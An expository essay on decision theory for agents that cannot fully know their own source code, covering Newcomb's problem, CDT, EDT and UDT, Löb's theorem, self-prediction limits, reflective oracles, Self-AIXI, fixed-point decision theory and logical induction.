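# Decision procedures for agents uncertain about their own source code

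## What it means to be uncertain about one's own source code

A programmer can write a program that prints its own complete source code, a technique called quining. A person cannot do the equivalent, because nobody has a listing of the process in the brain that produces each of a person's decisions.

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that takes in observations and selects actions, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Older theories mostly ignore the agent's knowledge of itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models place the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game, so it never has to think about itself. Some newer theories treat the agent as part of the world and assume it has access to its full source code. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision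 Theory* (2009) begins by asking the reader to imagine being an AI with such access. People are part of the world they reason about but cannot read the program they run, so they fit neither description.

Source code, in the broad sense used here, is a complete description of the program that produces an agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent can read it. The decision procedure is the part of that program that turns beliefs and goals into a choice. A policy, such as "take an umbrella if it is raining, otherwise leave it", is a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might receive. A self-model is whatever the agent believes about its own program, values, reliability and future actions. These beliefs may be wrong, as when someone expects to stay calm in a fire but panics.

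An agent's code is easy to confuse with its policy, which is how it would act in every situation. Two programs with completely different code can follow the same policy, just as two differently built calculators give the same sums. So an agent could know its policy without knowing its code, or have access to its code without having worked out its policy.

### Slepnev's three questions

In 2014 Vladimir Slepnev, a writer on decision theory, posted *Three questions about source code uncertainty*. He asked whether he was uncertain about his own source code, whether that uncertainty, if it existed, was logical, indexical or something else, and what the mathematically correct way to handle it was. The people who replied disagreed with one another on nearly everything.

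Several commenters thought that people are obviously uncertain about their own source code. One argued that anyone who knew their code could immediately upload their mind to a computer, given enough hardware, but nobody knows how to begin. Knowing only that one's mind is computable would not be enough. Another commenter thought that people can know their code in at least one sense, because they can know their DNA and upbringing, and a clone with the same upbringing would turn out much the same. This commenter also argued that anyone who can reliably answer hypothetical questions about their own actions already knows how they function.

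The reply was that people do not have this information. They don't know which unusual mutations they carry, they have forgotten many of the childhood experiences that shaped them, and they often act differently from how they think they would. That seems right about people, but a weaker version of the point about hypothetical questions still holds. An agent that could answer all of those questions would know its policy, which is the part worth knowing for many decisions.

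Other commenters doubted that the question made sense. Brains may have no clean division between software and hardware, and one commenter asked whether neuron growth or the release of serotonin would be part of the code. A defender replied that source code can mean any computable mathematical description of a thing. Under that definition, neuron growth and serotonin release are included in the description, which becomes very long.

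Commenters disagreed most about what kind of uncertainty this is. One suggested it was "just plain empirical", because people could in principle learn their own code and lack only a scanner that can watch many neighbouring neurons individually in real time. Another compared the problem to being unable to calculate the millionth digit of pi, which would make the uncertainty logical. The same commenter then argued that even a flawless reasoner would be left with many programs that fit everything it had done so far and differ only in situations it had never met, and called this remaining uncertainty indexical. Vanessa Kosoy, who posted as Squark, proposed a separate category, "introspective" uncertainty.

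Slepnev got the least help with how to handle the uncertainty. One commenter reasonably asked what handling it was meant to achieve. Another suspected that ordinary probability would break down. In probability theory, the chance that A and B are both true can be calculated by starting from either A or B, and the two methods must give the same answer. But if A is the claim "I am doing this calculation by starting from A", the choice of method changes whether A is true, and the answers differ. The example is contrived, but it shows that when an agent forms a belief about itself, doing so can change the fact the belief is about.

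### Four kinds of self-uncertainty

Much of the disagreement goes away once different gaps in an agent's knowledge get different names.

- Empirical: the agent does not know which program it is. A person who has never had a complete brain scan is in this position.
- Logical: the agent knows its code but not what the code will output. A chess program with its own listing in memory still has to run the search to find out which move it will make.
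- Indexical: the agent does not know which of several instances it is. Two identical robots wake in identical rooms, and neither can tell whether it is the one on the left.
- Corruption: the agent knows the code it is supposed to run, but the code that is actually running may differ. A robot has a correct copy of its design and a damaged memory chip.

One of Slepnev's commenters described how an agent might pass from ordinary uncertainty about its code to logical uncertainty. People today have the ordinary kind. Someone with a full scan of their brain would have the logical kind instead, since they could look up any detail but still not know everything the details imply. Soares and Fallenstein note in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that a reasoner can know both the laws of logic and a program's code without knowing the program's output. What the reasoner knows determines the output,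 but the reasoner hasn't computed it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells the philosopher John Perry's classic illustration of indexical uncertainty. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but still does not know that he is the man in the biography. If he had a printout of his own source code instead of the biography, he could study every line without realising that the program was his, so access to one's code is not enough for self-knowledge. The commenter who called ordinary ignorance of one's code "indexical" was using the word more loosely, to mean not knowing which of many possible people one is. A good enough scan would settle much of that uncertainty, but the robot could not learn from it which room it was in.

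Corruption is hard to treat as ordinary empirical uncertainty. An inspection could in principle reveal the damage, but the agent has to interpret the inspection with the same machinery that may be damaged. Kosoy's post *Followup to: Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, which tries to define intelligence for agents that are physical objects, describes a version of this problem in her earlier model. That model had built-in assumptions about the hardware running the agent's mind. If the agent discovered even a small violation of those assumptions at a very early time, it lost all grounds for trusting its own mind. For example, an agent whose model described it as a human brain, down to the particle physics, would lose those grounds on learning that it was a cruder simulation of one.

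Kosoy's revised model describes both an ideal version of the agent, which no outside force can tamper with, and its physical versions, which can break. What she calls "introspective" uncertainty belongs to the ideal version. It is the uncertainty that the agent's creator, such as a programmer, has about the creator's own decision algorithm. Indexical and logical uncertainty enter the formula separately. The model thus separates several issues that a single question about "my source code" would combine, but it is a definition of intelligence and gives no practical procedure for an agent that suspects it has been damaged.

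### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

An agent's beliefs about itself matter more because theories of choice use them in different ways, as two standard problems show. Robert Nozick published the first, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A transparent box A contains $1,000, and an opaque box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed which the agent will do, and put the million in box B only if it guessed that the agent would take box B alone. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

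| | Predicted: box B alone | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The prediction has already been made, so nothing the agent does now can change it. Let p be the probability that box B is full. Taking box B alone is worth 1,000,000p dollars on average, and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the agent takes both boxes whatever p is. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent usually gets $1,000.

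Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action with the highest expected value conditional on taking it, so the agent treats its own action as evidence. Given that the agent takes only box B, box B is full with probability 0.99, and the expected value is $990,000. Given that it takes both boxes, box B is full with probability 0.01, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes only box B, and with these payoffs it would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

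In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai first set out in 2009, an agent chooses the policy that is best as judged before any observation, and then follows it. The predictor works from an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure, so an agent whose policy is to take only box B generally finds it full, and one whose policy is to take both boxes generally finds it empty. The expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000, and the agent takes only box B. UDT and EDT differ once the agent sees something before choosing. Suppose box B is transparent too, the predictor fills it only for agents who would leave the $1,000 on seeing it full, and the agent sees the million. An EDT agent conditions on what it sees and takes both boxes. A UDT agent leaves the $1,000, because agents with that policy are the ones who find the box full.

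Philosophers who favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem point out that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, some of them accept that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, but still consider the act itself irrational.

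The prisoner's dilemma raises the same issue without a predictor. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither can communicate with the other. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use, the player choosing the row receives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting gives a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, both are deterministic, and both know this. A CDT agent assigns some probability p to the copy cooperating and treats p as fixed, because neither player's act causes the other's. Its expected score is then 2p if it cooperates and 2p + 1 if it defects, so it defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1. An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from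 defecting, and it cooperates. A UDT agent also cooperates, because both players run the same algorithm and will do whatever it selects.

Cooperation can still have the higher expected payoff when the other player is an inexact copy of the agent. If the other player matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 conditional on cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 conditional on defecting. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff as long as the chance of a match is above 75%. An agent that reasons this way therefore needs a fair estimate of how similar the other player is to itself, which is hard to get if it doesn't know its own source code.

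### What each theory asks the agent to know about itself

CDT has the weakest requirements. The agent need not assign a probability to its own act, and in Newcomb's problem CDT recommends the same act whatever the agent expects to do. But the agent does need a causal diagram of the world in which "my action" is a single point that it can set at will. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of a machine contains no such point. It contains transistors, which may break or overheat, and some choices take more computation than others. A diagram that leaves out the transistors also leaves out these possible failures.

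EDT needs more self-knowledge, though it is hard to specify how much. The agent has to give each available act a probability above zero, because conditioning on an event of probability zero means dividing by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with an EDT agent called Eve. If Eve is certain that she will take both boxes, she cannot evaluate taking one, so she takes both, as she expected. If she is certain that she will take one box, she takes one. In their account, extreme enough prior beliefs about her own behaviour can make Eve do anything.

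Ellery Eells argued that an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if it knows its own beliefs and desires. These cause the agent's choice, and the predictor bases its forecast on them. An agent that already knows them learns nothing more about the forecast from its choice. The probability that box B is full is then the same for both acts, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000. On this argument, EDT favours taking one box only when the agent doesn't fully know its own beliefs and desires.

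The argument requires agents to have considerable introspective knowledge. Critics including David Lewis replied that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, and that a theory of rational choice should cover them too. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know its beliefs and desires but not the mechanism that turns them into a choice, in which case the choice is still informative. Simon Huttegger, who developed a later version of the reconciliation, notes that the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. This is a realistic possibility for an agent that cannot read its own code.

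UDT requires the most self-knowledge. In Dai's original formulation, the agent knows its source code, S, and searches its description of the world for every place where S is run. It then picks the output that would be best across all those places together. It does not need to know its output in advance, since the purpose of the procedure is to determine it. The agent therefore starts with no empirical uncertainty about its program but plenty of logical uncertainty about what the program will do. Finding the copies is the hard part. Soares and Fallenstein ask how the agent is to recognise its own algorithm in an opponent if somebody has written it in a different programming language or deliberately obscured it.

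*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) observes that choosing a whole policy is not enough to produce cooperation with a twin under functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's close relative of UDT. In a purely physical causal model, one twin's policy does not influence the other's, so the agent also needs to know that both policies follow from the same piece of logic. The paper concludes that nobody can yet say how such an agent could find this out, even in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares rank this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

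*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learn about themselves from experience, without reading their code. Such an agent uses a single model of a universe that contains it to predict its own future actions along with everything else. It assigns probabilities to what it will do and revises them as it observes its own actions. If it has reason to think that another agent resembles it, perhaps because both derive from the same base model or have arrived at similar solutions to a task, it treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. This is EDT-style reasoning, and it can lead the agent to cooperate with the other agent.

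This is closer than Dai's starting point to the situation Slepnev was asking about. The convergence results have a demanding condition, which is that the agent's initial hypotheses must include the true universe, with the agent in it. Meulemans and colleagues construct agents that meet this condition, but they are idealised agents that begin with a prior over all computable universes. A person or a program of ordinary size has no guarantee that its hypotheses include the truth about itself.

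### Löb's theorem

An agent that reasons about itself by formal proof faces a further restriction, from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes the standard axioms of arithmetic. For a given statement P, one might expect such a system to be able to prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". That sounds like a modest claim, amounting to no more than that the system's proofs can be relied on. Löb showed that if a system proves that a proof of P would make P true, then it proves P. Writing □X for "X is provable", the theorem is

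□(□P → P) → □P

Löb's theorem implies that if the system cannot prove P, it also cannot prove that a proof of P would guarantee that P is true. The theorem therefore limits what a reasoner can conclude about its own reasoning.

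## Why a program cannot always predict itself

Besides the limit that Löb's theorem sets, agents have trouble predicting their own actions. The trouble starts when a program uses a description of itself to work out what it will do. Storing the description is not the problem, because a program can contain a complete description of itself in little space, without an endless series of nested copies.

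### How a quine contains its own description

A quine uses one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as quoted material. The trick also works in English:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up writing the whole line, instruction included. The quoted words don't have to contain a further quotation, so the endless series of copies never begins. Here is a quine in the programming language Python:

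    s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)

The program stores the quoted text, a template, under the name s. The final command prints the template with a quoted copy of itself in the gap marked %r.

A program can do more with its own code than print it. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any task a computer can perform on a program's code, such as counting its lines, someone can write a program that performs the task on its own code. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that two programs can access each other's code in the same way.

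### The diagonal argument

Suppose that someone offers a perfect predictor, P. It takes the source code of any program that chooses between left and right, and outputs the program's choice. An agent called D can defeat it as follows:

1. D obtains its own source code by quining.
2. D runs P on that code.
3. If P outputs "left", D goes right. If P outputs "right", D goes left.

Whatever P outputs about D is wrong. If P runs forever without an output, D never moves, and P fails to predict that too. The argument holds however P works, so no program can correctly predict every program.

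A second predictor could still be right about D every time by running P on D's code and reversing the output, although some other contrary agent would defeat that predictor. D can defeat P only if it learns the prediction before it acts, so P could be perfectly accurate if its output were hidden from D until afterwards. An agent that predicts itself can't hide the prediction this way, because it has the prediction as soon as it makes it.

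*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) puts forward a related principle. If an agent is free to choose, its action is not always predictable, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if it does not choose at random. D fits this description, but only when it sees the prediction first.

Agents that are not contrary can also get stuck. If an agent tries to predict itself by running its whole program, it also runs the step that starts the simulation, so each simulated agent starts another and none of them ever finishes. The same thing happens when two agents each try to simulate the other. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, observed that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

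### Predicting a decision faster than making it

Real agents have deadlines, so they cannot run simulations forever. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) considers deciders that have a fixed number of steps, T, to answer yes or no to numbered problems, where failing to answer in time counts as no. (In the full version, T grows with the length of the input.) Running a decider for T steps always reveals its answer, but Lloyd shows that no general method can always find that answer within T steps.

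The proof imagines a table of every decider's answer to every problem. Its top corner might look like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Contrary decider | no | yes | no |

The contrary decider looks up the answer on the diagonal, in bold, and gives the opposite. If some method could work out any entry within T steps, the contrary decider could use it and still meet the deadline, so it would be one of the deciders in the table, with its own number. It would then have to give the opposite of its own answer to the problem with that number, which is impossible. So any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider. Lloyd adapted the proof from a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns.

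Decisions are only sometimes unpredictable. Lloyd recalls that he used to study the menu at his regular restaurant for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chiles rellenos, as his wife always knew he would. Similarly, if a program calculates for an hour and then outputs "yes" regardless of the result, anyone who reads its last line can predict the output. Predictors that are allowed to make mistakes can also do better, and Lloyd notes that better algorithms can have lower failure rates. T counts steps of computation, so a faster computer may finish simulating the agent before the agent finishes deciding.

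Lloyd concludes that simulating one's own decision takes longer than making it. His proof supports this only for methods that have to work on every decision, and many particular decisions have shortcuts.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, doubt that free will depends on how fast a choice can be predicted. They imagine a computer, locked in a safe, that simulates a cook choosing his breakfast. Sometimes he makes a Canadian omelette in memory of his late wife. If the computer predicts the omelette correctly, whether it finishes before or after breakfast should make no difference to his freedom. They think it matters more whether the computer had to reproduce his thoughts about his wife to make the prediction. They conjecture that a computer able to reproduce the output of any program must, in most cases, go through a version of the same computation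 step by step. They have not proved this, partly because it is hard to say precisely what counts as the same computation.

### How randomness restores consistency

The diagonal argument assumes that the predictor must name a single action. Suppose instead that a forecaster announces a probability p that an agent will go left, and the agent responds by going left with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 0.8 then makes the true probability 0.2. The only fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after the agent reacts to it, is 0.5.

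An agent whose behavior changes more abruptly might go left if p, the announced probability that it goes left, is below 0.5, and right otherwise. No announced probability is correct for this agent, because even a forecast of 0.5 makes it go right every time. Fallenstein and colleagues handle such agents by making the predictor's answers random as well.

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question consists of a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle's answer must satisfy these rules:

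- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the answer is 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random, with any odds.

Let M be a program that queries the oracle about itself with p = ½ and returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, then M returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

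If 1 − q were greater than ½, the oracle would always answer 1, so q would be 1 and 1 − q would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − q were less than ½, the oracle would always answer 0, so q would be 0 and 1 − q would be 1, also a contradiction. So q must be ½, which the third rule allows. The oracle in effect tosses a fair coin, and M returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. M cannot exploit this by asking twice, because the oracle tosses a new coin for each question.

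Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that follows these rules for all such programs at once. An agent can use it to choose between two actions with expected utilities u₀ and u₁, both between 0 and 1. The agent writes a helper program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, then queries the oracle on whether that probability is above ½. If u₁ = 0.9 and u₀ = 0.5, the probability is 0.7, so the oracle returns 1 and the agent takes action 1. The method still works when the utilities depend on other agents that use the oracle.

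Matching Pennies is one such case. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both could predict each other's definite choice, the loser would always want to switch. With the oracle, each plays heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

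No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. But Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that a program can approximate one by repeatedly revising its answers. The answers converge on the right ones, although the program cannot tell how close they are. Wyeth and colleagues admit that assuming different players share the same oracle is hard to justify. The assumption is more natural for one agent that uses the oracle to model both itself and its surroundings.

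### Self-AIXI

An agent can also learn to predict itself from its past behaviour. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) describes such an agent, Self-AIXI. It is based on AIXI, an idealised agent that starts with a prior over all computable environments and plans by searching through every possible course of action. Self-AIXI replaces most of that search with predictions of its own behaviour.

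The agent has a prior over environments, as AIXI does, and another prior over policies that it might itself be following. Each time it acts, it raises the weight of the policies that made the action likely. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses about itself, one that it works on 80% of days and the other that it works on 20%. It then expects to work with probability 0.5. If it works today, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.8, and its probability of working tomorrow becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

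To choose, Self-AIXI considers each action available now and estimates its total future reward if it takes that action and afterwards behaves as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate:

chosen action = argmaxₐ Q(h, a)

Here h is the history so far, and Q(h, a) is the expected reward from taking action a and then following the self-model, with later rewards counting for less. Self-AIXI optimises only the present step. It chooses an action that it estimates to be at least as good as following the self-model. Each choice becomes new data for the self-model, which gradually learns the improvements.

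Self-AIXI uses predictions of its later actions to evaluate its present one. It avoids the diagonal problem because it can choose the present action without predicting it.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected reward of Self-AIXI's policy approaches that of AIXI's, under these assumptions:

- The true environment is among those to which the agent gives some prior weight.
- The agent's own policy is among the policies to which it gives some prior weight.
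- The agent's policy is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, if the agent took whichever action would leave it furthest short of the best possible reward, the shortfall would on average be only slightly larger than after the actions it really takes.

The requirement that the agent's own policy be among its hypotheses is hard to meet, because that policy depends on the agent's predictions about all of the others. Catt and colleagues left open which interesting classes of policies meet it. Wyeth and colleagues show that the class of all policies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out contains some version of Self-AIXI's own policy. However, they say that nobody has shown that the off-policy condition holds for any combination of policies and environments. The convergence theorem is therefore still conditional.

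Catt and colleagues also built a practical approximation of Self-AIXI, which beat an approximation of AIXI in three test environments and matched it in the other two. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the theorem's assumptions hold.

Wyeth and colleagues found a mistake in one of the original formulas that affects how the agent reasons about itself. In the example above, the agent should expect to work tomorrow with probability 0.68 if it is considering working today, and 0.32 if it is considering staying idle. The faulty formula uses 0.5 in both cases because it does not update the self-model on the action under consideration. Omitting this update turns an evidential decision theorist into something closer to a causal one.

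### Choosing among self-fulfilling predictions

Self-prediction can have more than one fixed point, meaning a prediction that comes true if the agent believes it. For example, a patient who expects a placebo to work may recover because of that belief, while a patient who expects no benefit gets none. Scott Garrabrant originated an approach to such cases called fixed-point decision theory (FixDT).

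In FixDT, the agent begins with a function b. For any set of probabilities p that the agent might adopt, b(p) is the set of probabilities that the agent thinks would then be accurate. The agent must choose a p that satisfies

b(p) = p

If several values of p satisfy b(p) = p, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected utility. At least one such fixed point always exists when b is continuous, meaning that small changes in p produce only small changes in b(p).

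Suppose that a nervous acrobat's chance of landing a jump is the square of her confidence, so b(p) = p². If she is 80% confident, her chance is 64%, so she is overconfident. Her confidence equals her chance of success only at 0 and 1. If landing the jump is worth 10 and falling is worth 0, FixDT selects a confidence of 1, which makes her certain to land it.

The approach can cover ordinary actions too. An engineer could wire a robot's motor to turn on when the robot is confident the motor will turn on, and to stay off when the robot is confident it won't. The robot then moves by choosing which prediction to believe, so it doesn't need a separate list of actions.

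The main difficulty is learning which predictions are self-fulfilling. Suppose the acrobat is unsure how her chance of success depends on her confidence, p. She gives half her weight to the true rule, p², and half to a false hypothesis that her chance is only half her confidence. If she were certain of success, her combined estimate of her chance would be ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75, so certainty seems overconfident to her. Her only remaining fixed point is 0, so she adopts it and falls. Under both hypotheses, her chance of success at that confidence is 0, so she gets no evidence against the false one however often she jumps.

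Exploration doesn't easily solve this. To test certainty directly, the acrobat would have to adopt a belief she currently considers inaccurate, which FixDT forbids. So exploration within FixDT's rules can never confirm a fixed point she doesn't already believe in. One possible answer is that every learner has this problem with actions it never tries, and that evidence from other beliefs can make a new fixed point look plausible. Such evidence helps when the acrobat has other fixed points to try, but here she has none.

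She may find it hard to stay at a fixed point even if she knows about it. If her confidence drops from 1 to 0.95, her chance of landing falls to about 0.90. If she then corrects her confidence to 0.90, her chance falls to about 0.81, and further corrections move her confidence towards 0. Confidence 1 is therefore a repelling fixed point, and confidence 0 is an attracting one. Agents that learn from experience tend to settle at attracting fixed points, whether or not those are good for them.

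### Can a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

FixDT treats a decision as a kind of prediction, but some philosophers think that an agent deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to its options. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes a weak version, on which the agent cannot give an option a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong version, on which it cannot give an option any probability. The strong version would be awkward for evidential decision theory, which needs a probability above zero for each available act. Rabinowicz suggests that the theory could survive by treating probabilities conditional on acts as basic.

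Wolfgang Spohn argues for the strong version using bets. If someone considers $90 a fair price for a bet that pays $200 when it rains, their probability of rain is 90/200 = 0.45. Suppose an agent slightly prefers option B to option A, but would switch to A for a gain of more than $4. If a bet on A costs $10 and pays $15, the agent buys it and does A, because the net gain is $5. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, the ratio of price to payout is the same, but the agent declines because the gain is only $2. Since the ratio does not determine whether the agent accepts, Spohn concludes that the agent has no betting rate for A, and therefore no probability for A.

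Rabinowicz replies that this argument assumes the agent is certain it will do A once it has bet on A, and even the weak version rules out such certainty about one's own choice. He then considers a repaired argument, in which the agent only thinks it likely that it will do A after betting. The repaired argument shows that offering the bet changes the probability the bet was meant to measure. He concludes that bets are a bad way to measure such probabilities, but that the probabilities may still exist. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), the philosopher James Joyce likewise objects that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

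Levi argues that the rules of rational choice would be useless to an agent that could predict its own choices. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B, and someone offers it a bet that pays $100 if it chooses A. It can take the bet and choose A, so it should be willing to pay anything up to $100. Its betting rate for A is therefore 1, which means it is certain that it will choose A. Levi holds that an option isn't really available if the agent is certain it won't choose that option. Only A is then available, so the rules of rational choice have nothing to rule out.

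Rabinowicz answers that an agent may be willing to bet on A and do A together without being willing to make the bet on its own. For example, a driver behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but would not accelerate if unsure of changing lanes. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, responds that an agent with such doubts does not control both the bet and the act, so it isn't deliberating about them in the relevant sense. But he concedes that an agent can coherently assign probabilities to its options as long as it doesn't use them to set fair bets or calculate expected values, though he thinks such probabilities are useless in deliberation.

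Rabinowicz has the better case in arguing that an agent's probabilities for its own choices are useful. An agent can save time by not thinking hard about an unattractive option that it is very unlikely to choose. Its probabilities can also matter to the decision itself. In the Death in Damascus example, a traveller can choose between two cities, and Death is probably waiting in whichever one he will choose. As he leans towards one city, he becomes more confident that he will go there and that Death is there, so the other city looks safer. To reason this way, he needs some estimate of what he is about to do.

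Alan Hájek goes further in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). He rejects the main arguments against such probabilities and suggests many theoretical roles for them. Vavova, who wrote a reply, says he considers the opposing view incompatible with mainstream epistemology and decision theory.

Levi does allow agents to predict their future choices. On Monday, Lloyd could have looked at his record and given a probability of 95% to ordering chiles rellenos on Tuesday. On Levi's view, he should set that probability aside when he opens the menu on Tuesday. But as Rabinowicz points out, starting to deliberate does not undermine the evidence for his earlier prediction.

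Defenders of Levi can still say that a prediction is no substitute for a decision. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer with a brain chip that lets scientists control her thoughts and behaviour. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, so she predicts she will go. Her prediction is based on evidence about what is likely, whereas a decision would be based on her reasons for going. Lloyd could have both kinds of grounds for expecting to order the rellenos, provided that knowing his record doesn't change his order. If seeing the 95% figure would annoy him enough to make him order fish, the figure would no longer be accurate once he saw it.

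## Assigning probabilities to one's own actions

A person can estimate the probability of ordering a certain dish from how often they have ordered it before. A program that can read its own code has a different problem. The code already determines what the program will do, and standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about anything that follows from what is already known. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every truth of arithmetic, a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that can assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or refuted and improves them as it gets more time to compute.

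### A market in logical statements

A logical inductor treats probabilities as prices. Each statement, such as "this program outputs 7", has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A slow process releases a few more proven theorems each day.

Traders are programs that buy and sell these shares. A trader's computing time must be polynomial in the number of days n, so n³ is allowed but 2ⁿ is not. A trader can find a mistake in the prices without knowing which statements are true. For example, if at least one of φ and ψ must be true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader that buys ten of each spends $5 on shares worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves φ or ψ.

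A trader's net worth on a given day can be valued in any way consistent with the theorems released by that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, so that it can gain without limit while risking only a fixed sum. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a market exists, and that a program can compute its prices. Each day their algorithm does the following:

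1. It adds one more trader from an endless list of all polynomial-time traders.
2. It gives the traders budgets and scales down any trade that could exceed them.
3. It combines them into one large trader, in which those later on the list count for less.
4. It searches for prices at which the large trader can make almost no profit, however the open statements turn out.

Step 4 always succeeds because traders have to respond smoothly to prices. If a trader would buy at 40 cents and sell at 60, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

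A trader could profit from any simple pattern not yet reflected in the prices, so the prices come to reflect such patterns, often long before the proofs are found. If the distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "the nth digit of π is 7" approaches 10 cents.

### What a logical inductor knows about itself

The market's prices are the output of a program, so some of the statements on the market are about the market. Write Pₙ(φ) for the price of φ on day n. Take any list of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write out efficiently, and two bounds, a and b. The introspection theorem has two parts:

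- If Pₙ(φₙ) is between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") is above 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is below a − δₙ or above b + δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") is below εₙ.

Here δₙ is a safety margin and εₙ an error, and both shrink to zero as n grows. So if the price of φₙ is 80 cents on a late enough day, the inductor is almost certain that the price is between 70 and 90 cents. The theorem gives no guarantee about prices very close to a bound.

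A statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents tests this ability. It is the market's version of the agent for which no announced probability is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues show that its price converges to 50 cents, ending up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on and profit from it. Reflective oracles avoid the same contradiction by answering at random. In a logical inductor, the far decimal places of the price provide the needed unpredictability.

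A second group of results concerns the inductor's later beliefs. Its price for a statement today approximately equals the price it expects to give later, so it never thinks "I doubt this now, but tomorrow I will learn that it is true". The self-trust theorem adds, roughly, that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

where ≳ means that the left side falls short of p by at most an amount that shrinks to zero. If the inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident of φ, its probability for φ on that supposition is at least about 95%, even if it finds φ unlikely today.

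The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually as the later price rises past p, because the result would be false under the sharp condition. Let φ be "my later price for φ will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the inductor should not defer to that price. It doesn't, though it still defers to its later prices on ordinary questions. Löb's theorem limits this kind of self-trust in formal proof, but a logical inductor can come to trust its later prices because it uses probabilities and tolerates small errors.

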